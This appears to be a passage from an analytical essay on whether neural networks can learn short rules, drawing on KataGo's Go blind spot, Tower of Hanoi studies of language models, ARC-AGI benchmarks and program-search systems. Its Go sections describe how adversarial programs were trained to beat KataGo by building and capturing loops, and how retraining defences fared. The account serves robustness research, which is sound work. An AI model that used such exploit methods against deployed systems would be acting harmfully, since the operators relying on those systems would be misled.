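The best evidence for Wu's explanation comes from small changes to positions. Wu compared groups that form a closed ring around other stones with groups that leave a gap in the ring. KataGo consistently misjudged the closed rings but had no trouble with the others. This was true whether the liberties were outside the ring or shared with the stones inside. KataGo's network also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, so Wu could see exactly which groups it misjudged.

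Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on a position from a real game. They changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring but left the best moves, the number of liberties and the fate of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. In the network's 26th layer, two or three of the 256 sets of values changed across the whole board. Later training on loops changed the same sets.

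These experiments leave little doubt that the closed loop triggers the error, but they don't show that the network counts liberties twice. Nobody measured such a count inside it, and Wang and colleagues warn that the error may start before the 26th layer. Wu's explanation also fits poorly with the input marks. Once a ring is down to three liberties, the network receives the correct number, yet KataGo often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The network's own wrong count may outweigh the correct mark, or the error may lie in judging the fight rather than in counting.

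Wu was more than 70% confident that his account was right in outline, and that the main cause was the combination of convolutional networks and scarce data. When RobertJasiek objected that this was guesswork about a black box, Wu answered, "Definitely it's not proven!" He added that he had some direct evidence from the network's activations but did not know the full mechanism.

### Retraining and new attacks

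If scarce data were the only cause, more examples should fix the problem. In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's training games to start from positions with loops, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. He made many of the positions by hand, and he included examples of the same group with different numbers of liberties. Within two months, KataGo's predictions for many such positions had changed dramatically. They improved first in positions close to the final capture, and Wu expected the improvement to spread gradually to earlier ones.

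By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 400 of its games against KataGo with 1,600 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing loops, but built them in a slightly different way.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up by a partly overlapping team, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. At 65,536 visits per move, far beyond what KataGo needs to outplay people, adversaries that capture loops did as follows:

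| Defended program | Won by the adversary | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo after a year of training on loops (December 2023) | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo after 1.4 years of it (May 2024) | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 26% |
| A player based on a transformer | 78% | 467% |

The second row involves a different adversary, so it does not mean that KataGo got worse between December and May. The newer adversary was trained against the May version and builds larger, more oblong rings. It also did better than its predecessor against the December version. KataGo had meanwhile learned to deal with the predecessor, whose win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3% after the developers added positions from its games to the training data.

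In the third defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's games in each round were against the adversary, a far larger share than in Wu's retraining. KataGo quickly learned to win over 95% of these games with 256 visits. Yet each new adversary still used loops, changing their size, their position and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues say people find all these versions about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learned from one did not carry over smoothly to the next.

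The defence gave some protection. A separate adversary that had not seen the earlier rounds won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, the defence also weakened ordinary play, and the final version lost 66% of ordinary games against the original KataGo.

For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a 16-layer vision transformer, whose attention can connect distant points on the board directly. It learned entirely from its own games and, with enough search, reached about the level of top human players. The adversary's share of compute looks large because the transformer had far less training than KataGo. Most of the adversary's compute went into its original training, and the extra training needed to beat the transformer took less compute than training the transformer itself. Before that extra training, the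 adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

### Architecture, data or self-play

A limit on what the network can express is the least likely explanation. The retrained versions of KataGo handled the original adversary's loops well, so a network of this kind can evaluate those positions correctly. The adversary's network was also convolutional and much smaller than KataGo's, yet it learned to build loops and capture them. Such networks may still be unable to evaluate loops of every size, but the attacks did not depend on extremely large ones.

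The transformer's failure weakens the idea that passing information between neighbouring points is the cause. Wu had said that he did not know whether a transformer would do better. His explanation may still be right for convolutional networks, and transformers may fail for a different reason. Tseng and colleagues mention ResTNet, a 2024 hybrid of the two designs, which handled loops better than a convolutional network of similar size but remained vulnerable.

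But replacing convolution with attention does not test Russell's broader complaint. The transformer's layers, like KataGo's, ordinarily have separate weights, so the same obstacle to learning a repeated step remains. A better test, which Tseng and colleagues did not try, would be a player that applies the same layers repeatedly, as some of the puzzle-solving networks described earlier do.

The shortage of examples clearly matters, since adding even a small share of loop positions changed KataGo's judgement within two months. But KataGo still lost to new versions of the loops after nine rounds of attack and defence had supplied plenty of them. The examples may have lacked variety by then, because each round's adversary built similar rings. Here the Go evidence comes closest to supporting Russell, because training mostly corrected cases that resembled the examples, whereas the two-clause definition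 of a group applies equally to every shape. However, in the experiments on connected points, a transformer that had failed with one set of examples learned the general method with another. Nobody has shown that a Go network would fail to do the same with loops carefully chosen and graded by size and difficulty.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause. When a program plays only against itself, both sides have the same blind spot. Neither tries to capture a ring, so the program rarely loses a game in a way that would correct its judgement. This explanation overlaps with the one based on scarce data, because self-play determines which positions the network sees. A learner that wrote its own programs for judging positions would have the same problem, since self-play would give it little evidence that its method was wrong.

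Two other attacks support this explanation because they don't involve loops. One is the early-pass trick. Tseng and colleagues found the other in the December 2023 version of KataGo. In that attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network has an input that marks moves the rule forbids. The adversary still won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it won none of 200 after KataGo had trained on such positions. Strong Go programs can therefore have serious gaps even where no information has to travel around a large group, and a successful attack alone is not evidence that circuits are a poor way to represent rules.

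Self-play cannot be the whole explanation either, since the nine-round defence included many games against a different opponent. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a broad population of opponents, or using methods that find attacks with less computation, but had tested neither. Their results cover KataGo networks only up to May 2024, when KataGo's developers began to release larger and stronger networks, which the researchers did not attack.

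## Language models that carry out, infer or write short rules

KataGo's network can only evaluate Go positions. A language model can also put a rule into words or code, so a system built on one can keep a short rule in any of three places:

- *In the weights.* The network applies the rule within a single pass, as Llama does when it adds 6 and 8.
- *In text.* The model writes out steps, reads them back and continues from there. The network has to apply the rule again at every step, and any step may go wrong.
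- *In a program.* The model writes code and a computer runs it. The computer does the repeating and hardly ever makes a mistake.

Russell's argument about circuit size applies directly only to a model's weights. His fifth premise requires that general-purpose systems have the same limit, but whether they do depends on how well text and programs can make up for it.

### Listing the moves of a puzzle

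A much-discussed study from Apple tested how reliably models follow a rule in text. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and n disks of different sizes. The disks start in a stack on one peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one. A short recursive rule solves the puzzle:

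1. Use this rule to move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to its destination.
3. Use this rule again to move the other n − 1 disks on top of it.

If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes one move, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The models tested were reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They had to list every move and could not run code. Claude solved nearly every puzzle with five disks, but accuracy collapsed at around seven or eight. R1 solved 18% of puzzles with eight disks and none with nine. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move usually came around move 40. Claude got more than 100 moves right with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, although the procedure is the same. Close to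 the collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had used little of their allowance. Including the algorithm in the prompt made no difference.

This looks like the failure Russell describes, but circuit size can't explain it. If we number the pegs 0, 1 and 2, move m goes from peg (m & (m − 1)) mod 3 to peg ((m | (m − 1)) + 1) mod 3, where & and | combine the binary digits of two numbers by "and" and "or". The stack ends up on peg 2 if the number of disks is odd and on peg 1 if it is even. For ten disks, m has at most ten binary digits, and a circuit needs only a few hundred gates to work out the move.

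Critics objected to the way Apple ran the tests. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, calculated that each move takes about ten tokens, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens can list the moves for twelve disks but not for thirteen. The objection is fair for the largest puzzles, and Apple later removed those with more than twelve disks. But the moves for eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models cut long lists short, since some outputs include a remark about doing this. That could explain an incomplete list, but it is unlikely to explain a wrong move at move 40.

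Critics also rightly objected that Apple's tests counted it as a failure when models didn't solve puzzles that have no solution. In a second puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same objection. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these cases, but they note that the models already had trouble with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

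In his most important test, Lawsen asked several models to write the rule as a program, a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 disks. Most of the answers were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas the list of 32,767 moves would take about 330,000. He admits that he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such code is probably in the training data, so writing it is weak evidence of a model's ability to reason. Hanoi is surely a stock example in programming courses, as they say. But the program's origin doesn't matter for Russell's fifth premise, because a system that can run the program is not subject to the limit.

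### How small errors add up

A model can apply a rule almost perfectly and still fail at a long task. If it gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, it gets t steps right with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task that a model completes with probability s, which is ln s / ln p steps. For an even chance of success, s is 0.5:

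| Accuracy per step | Steps with an even chance of success | Chance of solving 8 disks | Chance of solving 10 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | about 6,930 | 97% | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change a model's score on an ordinary test, but it would let the model complete tasks about ten times as long. A sudden drop to zero on long puzzles is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the rule.

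Sinha and colleagues tested how well language models follow a plan they don't have to make themselves. They gave the models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words, then showed them words one after another and had them keep a running total of the numbers. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. But the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the best open model in the test, fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing any reasoning.

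The error rate rose as the task went on, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. It rose partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers put wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, later answers got worse, and larger models were no less vulnerable. Language models are trained to predict how a text is likely to continue, and a series of errors is likely to continue with another error. Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem.

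Reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could take in one turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than about six numbers with 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error every 9,750 steps and Claude one every 1,900.

The models did poorly without reasoning because training had not found suitable weights, not because of the limits that theorems place on what a transformer can compute in one pass. Such weights exist, since shallow threshold circuits can add a list of numbers, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their task can in theory be done in parallel.

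### Noise in attention

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different account of the collapse. At each step of a task like Hanoi, the network should attend to a few tokens and ignore the rest. They propose that it always attends slightly to the wrong ones, and that these small errors accumulate over the text until they push the output past a threshold and the network outputs a wrong token.

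Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate r, and the other, q, is roughly the number of wrong directions in which the output can drift. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. Take r = 0.00001 as an illustration. Accuracy is then above 99.9% at 100 steps, 92% at 200, 46% at 400 and 10% at 1,000. A constant error rate that gave the same 46% at 400 steps would already have reduced accuracy to 83% at 100. Accumulating noise thus produces a long stretch of near-perfect results followed by a steep fall, which is easy to mistake for the point where reasoning breaks down.

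Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, the disks had shuffled labels so that a model couldn't recite a memorized solution. The prompt also explained that the disk to move is given by the position of the last 1, counted from the right, in the move's number written in binary. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell steeply on long lists, and the formula fitted this decline.

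The formula failed completely for one combination, Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow one prescribed method, the formula fitted. This is consistent with the many overlapping heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama, but the evidence is indirect. The good fit elsewhere doesn't prove the explanation behind the formula either, because a version in which the attention errors are uncorrelated fits about as well, though with less plausible values of q.

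If attention is the problem, making the right tokens easier to find should help. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply numbers as polynomials, which attached a different power of x to each digit. It then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. Zhou and colleagues similarly helped much smaller transformers add by labeling the digits.

*LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy for Hanoi and has it write the position after every move, which separates errors in choosing a move from errors in carrying it out. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. All these experiments predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, so the lengths at which older models fail don't show where today's best models fail.

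### A million moves without an error

A weaker model from 2025 went much further than eight disks once it had help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. Their system, MAKER, works like this:

1. *One move per call.* Each call to the model contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asks only for the next move and the position after it. The text never gets long, so the model has little to be distracted by.
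2. *Discarding suspicious answers.* The system throws away any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, since such answers are wrong more often.
3. *Voting.* It asks the same question repeatedly until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.

Voting works because independent errors rarely coincide. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the right answer wins by k votes with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). If one vote in a thousand is wrong and a move needs a lead of three votes, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in a billion, and the system completes all 20 disks 99.9% of the time. With a required lead of two, it would succeed only 35% of the time, and with a single vote almost never.

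Errors weren't completely independent in practice, and one move took 18 rounds of voting, but the system as a whole made no mistakes. The earlier collapse therefore seems to have come from how the model worked through a long text, not from an inability to apply the rule.

Supporters of Russell can point out that the loop was outside the network. Ordinary code, written by people, passed each position to the next call, counted the votes and repeated this a million times. The network supplied only the body of the loop. People also supplied the strategy, so the experiment shows that a system can carry out a short rule reliably, but not that it can find one.

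### Finding a rule from a few pairs

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a system can find a rule. In one task from the public part of ARC-AGI-1, each input is a 3 × 3 grid with some coloured squares, and each output is a 9 × 9 grid. The solver sees five such pairs. The output has nine blocks, one for each square of the input. A block is a copy of the whole input grid if its square is coloured, and empty otherwise.

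In Python, with a common array library, the rule is `numpy.kron(g>0, g)`. A small circuit can also compute it, because each of the 81 output squares depends on at most two input squares. The hard part is finding the rule from five pairs, so ARC is more relevant to Russell's third premise, about the number of examples, than to his second, about size. The five pairs contain plenty of information, since one output grid with ten possible colours can carry up to 269 bits, while 18 characters of Python at seven bits each take only 126. Given a list of useful operations, a learner that considered short programs first would have little trouble choosing among them.

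Scores on ARC-AGI-2, which uses harder puzzles of the same kind, rose quickly. The best models scored a few percent when ARC Prize released it in March 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54.2% that December, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached an ARC Prize-verified 84.6% in February 2026. Both scored far higher than the tiny TRM, which reached 8%.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pairs of grids with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to press buttons, watch what changes, work out the goal and then plan a series of moves. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes compared with people.

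These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model, returns the model's actions and determines what the model can still see of earlier turns. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize measured both itself, on games that it does not publish.

The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. Between turns, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's memory features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense the conversation when it gets too long.

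Two months earlier, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game from scratch each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

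| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | Unpublished | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Unpublished | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with both settings | Public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Unpublished | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Unpublished | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Unpublished | 99.9% |

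OpenAI measured both scores on public games itself. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" the benchmark and gives only the higher score. Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's earlier coverage and compares 62.7% with 7.8% instead, which is still a large rise. It also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to completing every level when run in a harness built by Nvidia.

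It isn't clear why the Provider Adapter helps so much. With its reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, compared with 35.2% in the Standard harness. There should be little hidden reasoning to keep in that setting, so the gain presumably comes mainly from a better record of the game. Either explanation has the same implication for Russell's argument, because the weights were identical in both tests and the text that the network could read on its next pass changed.

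Astra's notes show what a rule in text can look like. In one game with extending and rotating parts, it wrote a plan as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where 8 and 10 stand for colours. In another, it recorded the player's position as `P=(24,20)`, where P is a variable whose value changes during the game. ARC Prize describes such notes as compact symbolic models of the games and says that other models write similar but less precise ones. Nobody told Astra to use this notation. Russell says circuits lack this kind of language, but a trained network produced it when the task required it.

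### What the scores show about data

Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested it on about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions for each level among the people who finished. Astra, with the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. So it learned each game from less experience than most people needed. ARC Prize had expected people to remain better at this for longer.

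The comparison leaves out everything that came before the first move. Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A child may hear 100 million words by the age of twelve, about 100,000 times fewer. Word counts understate what a person brings to a new game, because children also see, touch and move, and evolution may have built in a good deal. Still, only very generous assumptions about these other sources would close the gap.

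Models may also have trained on tasks similar to those in the test. The version of o3 that did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 had trained on most of that benchmark's public training puzzles. Keeping test games unpublished prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but it may still have practiced on thousands of similar games.

The results therefore separate the data a network needs to learn a new rule from the data it needed to gain that ability, which Russell's figure combines. A pretrained network can pick up a new rule from a few examples, so being a circuit does not prevent fast learning, but building this ability took a vast amount of data. This fits Bengio and his co-authors' view that people learn to drive quickly because they already know so much, though it leaves open why the network needs so much more preparation than people do. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed,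 closed mechanics, unlike the real world, and says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

### Writing the rules of a game as code

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which the model can write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes. It then added one for combat, one for patrolling guards, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. For more complicated games, it built small software libraries.

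Researchers call a program of this kind a code world model. It takes a game state and an action and returns the next state. In 2024 Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis described WorldCoder, an agent that learns such a model through play. The agent acts and records what happens, and a language model writes a Python program to reproduce the record. When the program predicts a wrong result, the language model uses the mismatch to revise the code. Once the program matches the record, the agent can plan by running it. WorldCoder needed far less experience on small grid games than deep reinforcement learning did.

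Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a similar method in 2025 on ten board and card games, including four they had invented. Their system received a description of the rules and some recorded games, and wrote a program that computed the legal moves, their effects and the result. A standard search algorithm then used this program to choose moves. In nine of the ten games, the system did at least as well as the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it chose moves directly.

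A mismatch between the code and the record is much more useful than the error signal in ordinary training. It identifies a particular case where the rule is wrong, and the language model can read the faulty line and rewrite it. Gradient descent can only make small changes to thousands of weights in the direction that reduces the average error. Rare cases also have more influence when the rule is a program, because a single counterexample can rule it out.

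### Searching for programs

In these games, the system had to recover an existing rule. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, looks for programs that nobody has written. One of its problems concerned cap sets. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 lists of eight numbers in which each number is 0, 1 or 2, and the task is to choose as many lists as possible so that no three lie on a line.

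The researchers wrote a program that goes through the lists in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. They left blank the function that assigns the priorities. A language model read a few of the best functions found so far and wrote a new one. The system ran the new function and kept it if the resulting set was large. After a very large number of rounds, this produced a set of 512 lists, compared with 496 in the largest set known before. Only four of 140 runs reached 512.

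A search usually needed about a million proposals. There are about 10¹⁰⁵³ possible strings of 500 characters, far too many to try in order, so a function of that length could not be found by exhaustive search. The language model proposes programs that are likely to be worth running, as it did when Singhal and colleagues used it to learn parity.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, can rewrite whole files of code and needs thousands of proposals rather than millions. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. It also found a rule for assigning jobs in Google's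 data centres that recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.

The matrix result doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute between circuits and programs, because the code that AlphaEvolve improved was an optimizer that searched for the multiplication scheme by gradient descent. A network wrote a program that adjusted numbers in much the same way as the network's own training had.

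These methods need an automatic way to score a program, such as counting the points in a cap set or comparing predicted moves with actual ones. Many questions people ask a language model have no such test.

### Whether a written program closes the gap

One side of the dispute can say that the fifth premise is now false. Language models are built from circuits, yet they can write down in a few lines the rules that such systems were said to be unable to represent compactly, and they can apply those rules to inputs of any length. People use pencil and paper to multiply large numbers, and we still say they can multiply. On this view, a language model should likewise be judged with access to a computer.

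Russell could accept all of these results and still cite them as support. Programs are the better language for such rules, and the systems improved when they could use them. GPT-5, for example, found the secret parity only when it could run code. People had also invented the programming language, built the interpreter and written the enormous amount of code on which the model trained. The network learned to imitate programmers by the same method as before, which needed a lot of data. Writing a good program doesn't change the network's weights, so the program isn't available in the next conversation unless somebody saves it.

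The two sides are largely answering different questions. The evidence is clearly against Russell's fifth premise on whether a whole system can get round the limits of one pass, at least where a short program exists and something can check it. He looks right that programs are a better language than weights for these rules, and few of his opponents would disagree. The two sides still disagree about whether the field needs a new kind of learner. According to Stellar Moments, Russell said in February 2026 that we are "stuck in a paradigm that is fundamentally impoverished". Astra's results came seven months later from a model of broadly the kind he was criticizing. They are hard to reconcile with "stuck", though they don't settle what is still missing.

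His own example of success, AlphaFold, is a neural network trained by gradient descent to predict the shapes of proteins. He praised it as carefully engineered machine learning built on knowledge of the subject. Its designers built in facts about geometry and had it run the same layers several times, so it is closer to a loop than a plain feedforward network is. If that counts as the right approach, then his objection applies only to circuits without structure.

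Go gives a reason not to expect too much from written programs. A language model could easily write the two-clause rule for groups of stones, but KataGo already had exact code for capturing and still lost ring-shaped groups. Nobody knows a short, fast program for judging a position many moves before the capture.

### Four or five examples

Russell's most direct reply is that a person needs a handful of examples, while a current system may need billions. For Conway's Game of Life, one can calculate how much data is needed.

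The rule of Life depends only on whether a square is alive and how many of its eight neighbours are. There are 18 combinations, so a learner given this fact has to find 18 yes-or-no answers. On a random 32 × 32 board with half its squares alive, even the rarest combinations, such as a live square with eight live neighbours, each appear about twice. Five such boards will almost certainly include all 18. Springer and Kenyon trained each of their networks on a million boards, and most of the smallest networks still failed.

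This partly supports Russell, with a factor of 200,000 in place of a billion. Gradient descent can waste data badly on Life, but the longer encoding isn't the cause, because a plain lookup table would do almost as well as the rule. A square and its eight neighbours can form 512 patterns, and in five boards each appears about ten times on average. The chance that all 512 appear is about 98%, so a learner could fill in the whole table from five boards without knowing that only the count matters.

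Reconstructing Life from five boards would show very little about how a language model learns from examples, because its training data are full of descriptions of the game. An 18-entry table like Life's can encode 262,143 other rules, most of which have no name or Wikipedia page. Five boards from one of those would be a fairer test, though the model would still have got the idea of counting neighbours from what people wrote about Life.
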